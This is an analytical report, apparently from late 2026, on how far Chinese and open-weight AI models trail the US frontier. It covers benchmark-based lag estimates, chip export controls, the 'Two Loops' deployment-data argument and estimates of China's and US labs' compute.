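# Can AI labs with fewer chips stay near the frontier? Judging the roles of efficiency and deployment data

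## What is claimed about labs with fewer chips

Several AI labs, most of them Chinese, release general-purpose models that perform about as well as the best American models did some months earlier, despite having far less computing power than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Analysts disagree about how they do this. Some credit efficient engineering. Others credit the Chinese practice of giving models away, which lets labs build on each other's work, or copying from American systems. Another explanation, which gained support in Washington in 2026, is that AI used in Chinese factories, warehouses and robots produces data that American labs cannot easily get. The question matters to anyone forecasting the gap. It also matters for US policy, because Washington restricts chip sales to China on the assumption that computing power limits what a lab can build.

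### Models, compute and open weights

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which produce text and computer code by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from patterns in very large collections of text. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numerical values. In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. According to Third Way, a Washington think tank, laws most often define frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them, but that definition would exclude a lab with few chips however good its models were.

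Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. Researchers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in chips. The use that gets the most attention is the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases. Before that run, the lab spends compute on smaller trial runs, on generating artificial training data and on models it never releases. After release, it needs chips for inference, which means running the model to answer users' requests.

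*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures come from documents the companies filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million, with final runs taking 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, a quoted price for "training" a model can leave out more than three quarters of what the lab spent on compute to develop it.

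This is also why following might take less compute than leading. A lab at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale, while a lab behind it can read about those few and skip the rest. If this were the only factor, followers would put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent when Denain and Wu exclude its Hailuo video models, though they call that figure a lower bound. They draw no firm conclusion from three companies, which are too few to support one.

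Customers use closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, by sending requests to the developer's service, and never receive a copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) reserves the term "open-source" for models whose code and training data are also public, and few Chinese releases meet that definition. Open weights spread quickly because they cost nothing to copy. A drawback for the lab that made the model is that it does not see what companies do with copies they run on their own servers.

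### Why Chinese labs are short of chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, responded with chips designed to stay within the limits. One, the H800, has the same peak speed as the company's then-leading H100 but moves data between chips more slowly. A year later the department restricted those chips too, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Chinese manufacturers cannot easily make up the shortfall, because the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds and which it may not sell to China. In July 2026 engineers in Shanghai still described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind, according to *Reporting Back from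 WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that worked through intermediate steps before answering, and made its weights free to download. On mathematics and coding tests, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview only four months earlier. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips.

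DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. R1 was therefore partly a product of the gap in the first export controls, and it did not show that the controls had failed. But its release made it hard to ignore the question of whether labs with fewer chips can stay near the frontier, and strong open models from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai over the following year kept people asking it.

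### The "Two Loops" argument

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) makes the fullest case that data helps make up for having fewer chips. Ngor Luong is a senior policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects US national security. The Commission published the study in March 2026 as a staff paper, so the commissioners do not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

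Luong first describes what the paper calls the digital loop. Chinese labs publish weights under permissive licences and charge little for the versions they host themselves. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on one composite index. The low cost attracts users. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and by the end of that year developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong argues that adoption then leads to better models, because labs can refine one another's base models without paying for the expensive early stage of training. Smaller firms can also adapt the models to niche uses, and unknown labs can build reputations that attract staff and capital.

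These numbers are good evidence of adoption, but weaker evidence that adoption makes the models better. Luong's example of labs refining each other's work is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training an Alibaba model on R1's answers, and which by DeepSeek's account beats OpenAI's o1-mini. But in that case a large model was used to improve a small one. A table in *Two Loops* lists Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 as the basis of R1 itself, but they are the basis of the small distilled versions, and R1 was built on DeepSeek's own V3. Luong's claim is better supported for methods. R1 popularised large mixture-of-experts designs among open frontier models, and leading labs everywhere now use them. These designs use only a small part of the model's parameters for each token.

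The argument for the physical loop starts with an estimate, which Luong cites from the research group Epoch AI, that leading American companies may run out of high-quality public text for training between 2026 and 2032. After that, whoever holds data that is not on the internet would have an advantage. China has the world's largest manufacturing base, dense networks of connected sensors and a government that subsidises AI adoption, so each AI system installed in a plant or a warehouse can record what happens there. Those records improve the model, and the better model takes on harder jobs, which produce richer records. Beijing has built institutions around this idea. It declared data a factor of production in 2020, alongside land and labour, founded a National Data Administration in 2023 and now lets companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets.

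Luong sees small specialised models as the link between the two loops. A system that checks parts for defects on a production line, as in the Guangdong factory that is the paper's main case, does not need to write essays or prove theorems. Its makers can take a free base model, fine-tune it in days on pictures from the line, and run it on modest hardware beside the machines. Luong relies on a position paper by Nvidia researchers, who expect small models to do most of the routine work inside AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. If they are right, the digital loop supplies a growing stock of base models, and the physical loop deploys them and collects the data.

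The policy conclusion is therefore that export controls restrict the chips that frontier training needs but do little about a cycle that runs on small models, free weights and factory data. Even controls that work as intended "may not prevent China from building AI advantages rooted in its physical economy." Luong wants Congress to consider how to respond to this cycle.

Luong acknowledges that the best closed American models "remain a step ahead" on key benchmarks and that American products lead in most kinds of application. US models received 93 percent of worldwide visits to language-model websites in August 2025, according to one count that Luong cites. Privacy and security rules also keep China's large consumer apps from sharing their data, and a cofounder of Z.ai complained in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that the country's good data was "fragmented and scattered". If so, that is a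 problem for the physical loop, because when factories each keep their own records, someone needs access to all of them to build one large dataset.

The argument has since appeared in other reports. According to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷*, an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) that relays Reuters, the Commission said in an August 2026 report that China was systematically gathering business, operational and physical-world data that web crawlers cannot reach, and that its factories and industrial robots might give it an edge in robot software. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has a chapter on data. Outside government, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also describes China as competing on deployment, partly because it recognises its own constraints.

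### Catching up in what?

*Two Loops* uses "close to the frontier" to mean quite different things. Its first claim is about general models, which answer questions, write software and do mathematics. Here the phrase means close to the best such model in the world, as measured by the familiar benchmarks.

The factory example is about specialised industrial models, which are judged on whether they do one job well and cheaply. A lab or manufacturer could lead the world in such models while being years behind on general ability. Luong likewise says that China might gain the advantage in industry even if its leading models continue to lag. This is a serious claim about economic competition, but better defect detection in Guangdong's factories does not by itself bring Qwen closer to GPT in general ability.

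Robot models are a third case. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements and usually start from a pretrained language and image model. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, built its InternVLA-M1 on a small Qwen model. Physical data matters more for these models than for a chatbot, but Luong's conclusion about chips also looks most doubtful here. After visiting Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues were convinced that China's lead in robot hardware is real and durable, and that the bottleneck is software and training, "the layer most exposed to compute restrictions." On that view, chip controls do affect the physical loop, at least for robots.

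Some Chinese scientists expect general intelligence to come from machines that act in the world. If they are right, robot data would eventually improve general models too. Luong treats this as a possible path that American policy neglects. It is the most ambitious form of the argument and needs separate evidence, because success in a factory does not show that robot data improves general models.

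### Four claims to test

Taken apart, the argument makes four claims, and any of them could hold while others fail.

1. **The labs do stay close, with far fewer chips.** This takes two measurements, one of the lag (how long ago the frontier stood where the trailing lab stands now) and one of the compute shortfall (how many times more compute the leader has). A third step is easy to forget. Methods improve every year, so last year's frontier gets cheaper to reach, and a lab with a fraction of the compute should arrive there after some delay without any special advantage. Only if the real lag is shorter than that delay is there something left to explain.

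2. **Efficient engineering explains it.** Chinese labs may get more out of each chip. For this to close the gap, though, they must be more efficient than their American rivals, not merely more efficient than they used to be.

3. **Openness and copying explain it.** Here the dispute is sharpest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities taken out of American models, chiefly through distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Brookings replies in effect that distillation can only do so much, and that Chinese labs publish real innovations which American researchers recognise. An essay from Epoch AI raises a different doubt: the labs with the most compute read the same papers and can copy too, all the more easily when the other side's models are open.

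4. **Deployment data adds to it.** This is the distinctive part of *Two Loops*, and the part with the least direct measurement behind it.

The explanations are tested in the order listed, because each has to account only for what the earlier ones leave unexplained. The lag comes first, then the shortfall and the delay it predicts, then engineering, then learning from rivals. Deployment data takes several steps. Chatbots and coding tools come first, because labs there have the most usage data and the shortest path from a user's reaction to the next version of the model. Next are factories, warehouses and robots, including what they record and who receives it, and then the trials in which robots learned from their own work. The last test is whether any of that industrial data improves a general model.

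## Measuring how far behind a lab is

Published estimates of how far the best Chinese or open-weight models trail the frontier range from about six weeks to about eight months, even for models released within three months of each other. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and a few conventions for calculating the lag.

### From test scores to months

An analyst combines each model's results on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions or tasks, into a single score. The analyst then finds when the frontier first reached the trailing model's score and counts the lag from that date. Some analysts compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 the choice makes little difference for the strongest models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

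Combining the results is the hard part. A plain average gives as much credit for ten extra points on an easy test as on one that defeats most models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, deals with this by borrowing item response theory from exam design. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) = 1/2, so a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI records which models solved which tasks and finds the values that best fit those results.

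Under this formula, a given difference in capability between two models multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The odds, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so when two models face the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 percent on each benchmark and how steeply scores rise with capability. Models can be compared without all taking the same tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Scores shift as new results come in. For example, Epoch AI at first placed Google's Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2, but a few months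 later it had GPT-5.2 slightly ahead.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests new models, sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. Version 5, from October 2026, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 objects that hand-set weights don't account for how hard each test is. In the version current in July, 58 percent of the weight went to short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Because the tests change between versions, the company also publishes a Progress Index for comparing models over time.

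*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses benchmarks typical of each instead of a single scale. The best result in an era counts as 100, and a model's score is its average across the era's tests. The paper then measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era. This differs from the lag, because the frontier may be several releases further on by the time an open model matches that first model.

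Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts also need a rule for choosing the date from which to measure the lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the first closed model that matched or beat the open one. Counting from the last frontier model that scored below the open one is also defensible and gives a longer lag. scaling01 reports both figures, along with a third from trend lines fitted through each country's leading models.

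### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the model performs about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performs like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, show where this difference comes from.

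| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges, selected by CAISI | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles, semi-private set | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
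| FrontierScience | olympiad and research-style science | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on four of these tests and more than 30 behind on the other three. CAISI's combined scores are 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro, a difference of 460 points. Each 200 points changes the odds of solving a task by a factor of three, so V4 Pro's odds are lower by a factor of 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. The formula predicts that V4 Pro will solve a task about 40% of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it 90% of the time, and about 7% of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it half the time. The factor of 12.5 is approximate; *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points, which would make the factor about 14.

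CAISI tried to make the comparison fair by committing to its benchmarks before seeing the results, running V4 Pro on its own rented hardware with the developer's recommended settings, and reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. But the eight-month lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives each of five domains a fifth of the total. The hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth because each was the only test in its domain, and PortBench counts for a tenth because it makes up half of software engineering. V4 Pro did worst on these three tests, which together carry half the weight. A suite with more mathematics would have produced a shorter lag.

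### Kimi K3: six weeks or five months

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and scaling01 calculated its lag behind the frontier on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, the frontier models scoring just above and below K3 were 1.2 and 1.6 months old, and interpolating between them gives a lag of about 1.5 months. On the ECI, K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in February and March, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Using trend lines gave longer lags of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. Raschka gets a lag of 95 days using the Progress Index and counting from the day the weights became public.

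Moonshot's announcement made K3 look even closer to the frontier. Across the 35 benchmarks it published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None covered hacking or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well short of the frontier in hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

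### Why the answers differ

Both examples suggest that trailing models do relatively well on public tests. As Cloutier and colleagues describe, a developer can build many training exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark, and the model then improves more at the benchmark than at the work it is meant to represent. Distillation from stronger models may have a similar effect. Tests whose questions or answers stay private are harder to prepare for.

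In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, which gives 60 percent of the weight to private test sets or held-out answers. The change was close to an experiment, because the same models were scored on different tests. Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on the old version. On the new one it was 12 points behind, at 46 to 58.

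Secrecy may not explain all nine extra points, because version 5 also gives a larger share to hard science. K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions (37 percent against 68), and on scientific research tasks (34 against 63). Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's own figures include a similar deficit in scientific computing. The gap also varied by type of task when CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025. That model was half a point behind GPT-5 on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but scored 40 percent to GPT-5's 73.5 on the hacking test Cybench.

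The step from K3 to K3.1 Pro shows how uneven progress can be. In three months, Moonshot's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 13 to 67 percent, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis measured, while its score on a research-level physics test rose from 23 to 25 percent. Moonshot may have tuned the model to Terminal-Bench's style of test or made it much better at command-line work, and Terminal-Bench scores alone cannot distinguish the two. Either way, an index that gives such tasks a lot of weight will show Moonshot close behind the leaders.

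Test conditions can also lengthen the measured lag a little. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, did not look for the settings under which open models perform best, and thinks it slightly underestimated the models' abilities as a result.

### The lag in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model as of early December. It scores 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached on September 1. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to customers on October 23, a lag of 52 days, and published the weights on November 4, a lag of 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until the trailing lab releases a better model. An estimate made on release day is therefore the smallest one possible for that model.

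The frontier had also advanced by December 3, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. Raschka also places the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. So at least among labs that publish weights, being American and having access to unrestricted chips does not guarantee a shorter lag.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* compares models on a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had in March or April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

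Tests by Britain's AISI give slightly shorter lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. On the simulated network attack, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three newer simulations, a lag of four to five months when K3.1 Pro was released.

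Raschka's estimate of three months is therefore best read as the low end for general ability, because the method uses whichever of the two possible dates gives the shorter lag and relies on a family of tests on which Moonshot does comparatively well. CAISI's estimate of eight months is closer to the high end, since it depends heavily on a few tests that V4 Pro did badly on. Most of the careful estimates for 2026 fall between three and eight months, but on some kinds of agentic coding there is no measurable lag.

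### Is the lag shrinking?

Four groups have measured the lag, or something close to it, more than once.

| Measured by | Quantity | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues | time to match an era's first closed model | 8.5 months (reasoning era) | 4.8 months (agent era) |
| Raschka | lag when weights became public | 130 days (DeepSeek R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
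| AISI | lag in hacking | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Epoch AI | average lag on the ECI | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) |

Cloutier and colleagues find the clearest trend, in which the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era. But there have been only three eras, and the result depends on which model they measure from. They measure the agent era from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it.

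The lag estimate for the reasoning era is even less reliable. Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 counts from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, so on the Progress Index R1 had caught up by January 2025. On the SemiAnalysis tests, R1 was still 12 points behind, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May. Catching up therefore took either four months or eight and a half, depending on the measure, and with the shorter figure the lag no longer halves.

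Epoch AI's estimate of the lag moved in the other direction, from three months (about seven ECI points) in October 2025 to four months (eight points) in May 2026, but this change is equally weak evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average since the agent era began, so a single release can move the lag by more than a month. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four. CAISI's trend lines also show a fairly steady American lead of roughly eight months.

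The evidence that the gap narrowed in hacking is stronger, because AISI ran the same kind of tests throughout. But the narrowing seems to have stopped, as AISI wrote in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

Comparing growth rates is another way to check whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, the lag would shrink by about five months a year, so the current lag, which Mozilla puts at about 4.4 months, would disappear within a year. Mozilla's chapter heading states that open models have already caught up on capability, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Most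 of the measurements suggest that the lag is shrinking, but Epoch's and CAISI's do not, and together they do not establish a trend.

### Forecasts with dates on them

Policymakers often want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long a trailing lab will take to reach today's frontier. It equals the backward-looking lag only if both sides improve at the same rate. In Mozilla's figures, the task length of closed models is 1.74 times that of open ones. Closed models took about 4.4 months to increase their task length by that factor, which is the backward-looking lag. Open models are improving faster, so they would need only about three months.

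In July 2026 scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7 but gave only to selected users because of its hacking ability. Epoch had not scored the model, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and got 161. The trend line for leading Chinese models would reach 161 on March 7, 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Moonshot and Z.ai were improving faster, and their separate trend lines would reach it on December 23 and December 31, 2026, respectively. The 90 percent intervals began on November 7 for Moonshot and October 24 for Z.ai.

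Later results suggest that the March date was too late. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model could build complete working attacks on its own, the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart. In October, K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Fable 5 has an ECI score of 160, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Neither result is an ECI score, which is what scaling01 forecast, so they test the forecast only indirectly. They fit the early part of the ranges for Moonshot and Z.ai better than they fit the forecast for China as a whole.

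Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra higher. A lab that matched Mythos Preview in late 2026 was therefore still several points behind the frontier.

Forecasts that the lag will vanish have a poorer record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used the Artificial Analysis index to forecast the date in the title. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. scaling01's article shows how much such forecasts depend on the index. If the trends continue, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never do on the ECI.

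### Models that labs have not released

All these lags compare public models, and labs finish models before they release them. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public could not use a model of about the same general ability until June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues note an earlier case, in which OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model.

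The effect on the lag is simple to write down:

lag in development = lag between releases + leader's delay − trailing lab's delay

The lag between public releases matches the real lag if both sides hold their models back for the same length of time. If the leader waits longer, as scaling01 thinks it does because American labs do more safety testing, the public lag understates the real one. The extra testing alone might add a month.

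GLM-5.3 shows how much the measured lag can depend on the starting date. It was available by August 21, 2026, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. Anthropic's analysis supports treating it as roughly level with Mythos Preview in hacking, but not in other abilities. If the two models were roughly level, the lag was at most two and a half months from the public release of Fable 5, four and a half from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and nearly six from the first known use inside Anthropic. Even the last figure is not a true development lag, because nobody outside Z.ai knows when GLM-5.3 was finished.

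Unreleased models affect the forward-looking lag more than the backward-looking one. The backward-looking lag depends only on when the leader first reached the trailing lab's present level, so it doesn't change if the leader also has a much stronger model. When scaling01 added Mythos Preview to the comparison, Kimi K3's backward-looking lag stayed at about five months because K3 was much weaker than Mythos Preview. But a lab trying to catch up has to match whatever the leader has by then, including unreleased models.

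## Estimating how much less compute it has

A lag of three to eight months is surprising only if the trailing labs have far fewer chips. AI developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so analysts estimate compute in two ways. Some add up the chips that a country or a lab has bought, made, smuggled in or rented. Others calculate how many chips it would take to do the work that the country or lab does with them, mainly training models and answering users.

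Both methods give results in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines this unit as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for inference (answering users' requests). The H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 restrictions, counts as only 0.15 H100s, although it is arguably better than an H100 at inference.

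### Counting China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of newsletter articles from spring 2026, applies each method to China as a whole. Aqib Zakaria counted chips and estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the companion article rounds this to 2.7 million.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
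| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident in the figure for legal imports, because the companies that sold the chips report their sales. The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low end equals the sum of the four low figures, and its high end equals the sum of the four high ones, so the true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction.

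Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 29, 2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch looked at both ends of the trade, diversion and resale. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains, about half of them in a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch assumes that roughly a quarter of smuggling becomes public, though it allows for 10 to 80 percent. After discounting for false allegations and chips that never arrived, it gets a median of 530,000 from this evidence.

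For the Chinese end, Epoch estimated about 700,000 by multiplying the number of grey-market dealers by their likely sales. The method comes from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), whose median estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips. Epoch's total is higher than Zakaria's mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Trade statistics also suggest a large flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Using Epoch's median for smuggling would raise Zakaria's total to about 3 million.

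### Working back from the workloads

Nick Corvino's estimate, in the second ChinaTalk article, is also 2.8 million. Corvino estimates that China's chatbots, business software, video generators, recommendation feeds and surveillance systems would need 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, for example at night, so at 55 percent utilisation this work needs about 431,000. Training adds another 128,000. For the training figure, Corvino starts from the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for V3, adds 50 percent for likely underreporting, and scales up to a year of runs at about twenty labs and state bodies.

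Together these make a minimum of about 558,000 chips. The last step assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are doing anything at a given moment, because the rest are in transit, waiting for installation or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

With 10 percent the answer is 5.6 million, and with 30 percent it is 1.9 million.

Corvino and Zakaria compared their totals only after finishing, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Corvino's result depends heavily on a rough guess. Corvino's calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or between training runs. Only about 280,000 are running at a given moment, and dividing that by 0.20 gives 1.4 million. Zakaria's count therefore deserves more weight, even though two of its four parts are very uncertain.

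### What the leading American labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
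| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch based its OpenAI estimate fairly directly on the company's disclosed data-centre power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. It converted this capacity into chips using the power needs of Nvidia's main chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports a similar estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bill, which was reportedly $16 billion in 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wider because Google and Meta also use their chips for cloud customers, advertising and recommendations.

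These figures are now a year old. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and forecasts of its power capacity imply about the same growth in 2026. If the forecasts are right, OpenAI alone will end 2026 with around 7 million H100-equivalents.

### Why the shortfall has no single value

The size of the shortfall depends on what an analyst compares.

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
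| AI chips located in the US and in China, 2022 onwards | 7 to 1 |
| Five leading American labs and all of China, end of 2025 | 2 to 1 |
| Inference chips at OpenAI and in all of China, 2025 | 2 to 1 |
| R&D compute spending at OpenAI and Z.ai | 23 to 1 |
| Final training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33 to 1 |

According to Epoch's import data, the US has 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China has about 10 percent, including the chips it makes itself. This is the most relevant comparison of the two industries' overall strength. But much of the American compute belongs to companies that do not build frontier models, so the five labs have only about twice Zakaria's total for China. Without rented capacity, China's total falls to 1.8 million, close to OpenAI's 1.7 million. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions a similar estimate, that OpenAI has about as much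 compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

Each Chinese lab, however, shares the national stock with shopping sites, video apps, state agencies and dozens of other developers. The spending figures that Denain and Wu collected are a better guide to how much compute one lab has. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in a year, and about 35 times as much as MiniMax. Prices differ between countries, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the difference in chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large cloud businesses, probably trail by much less.

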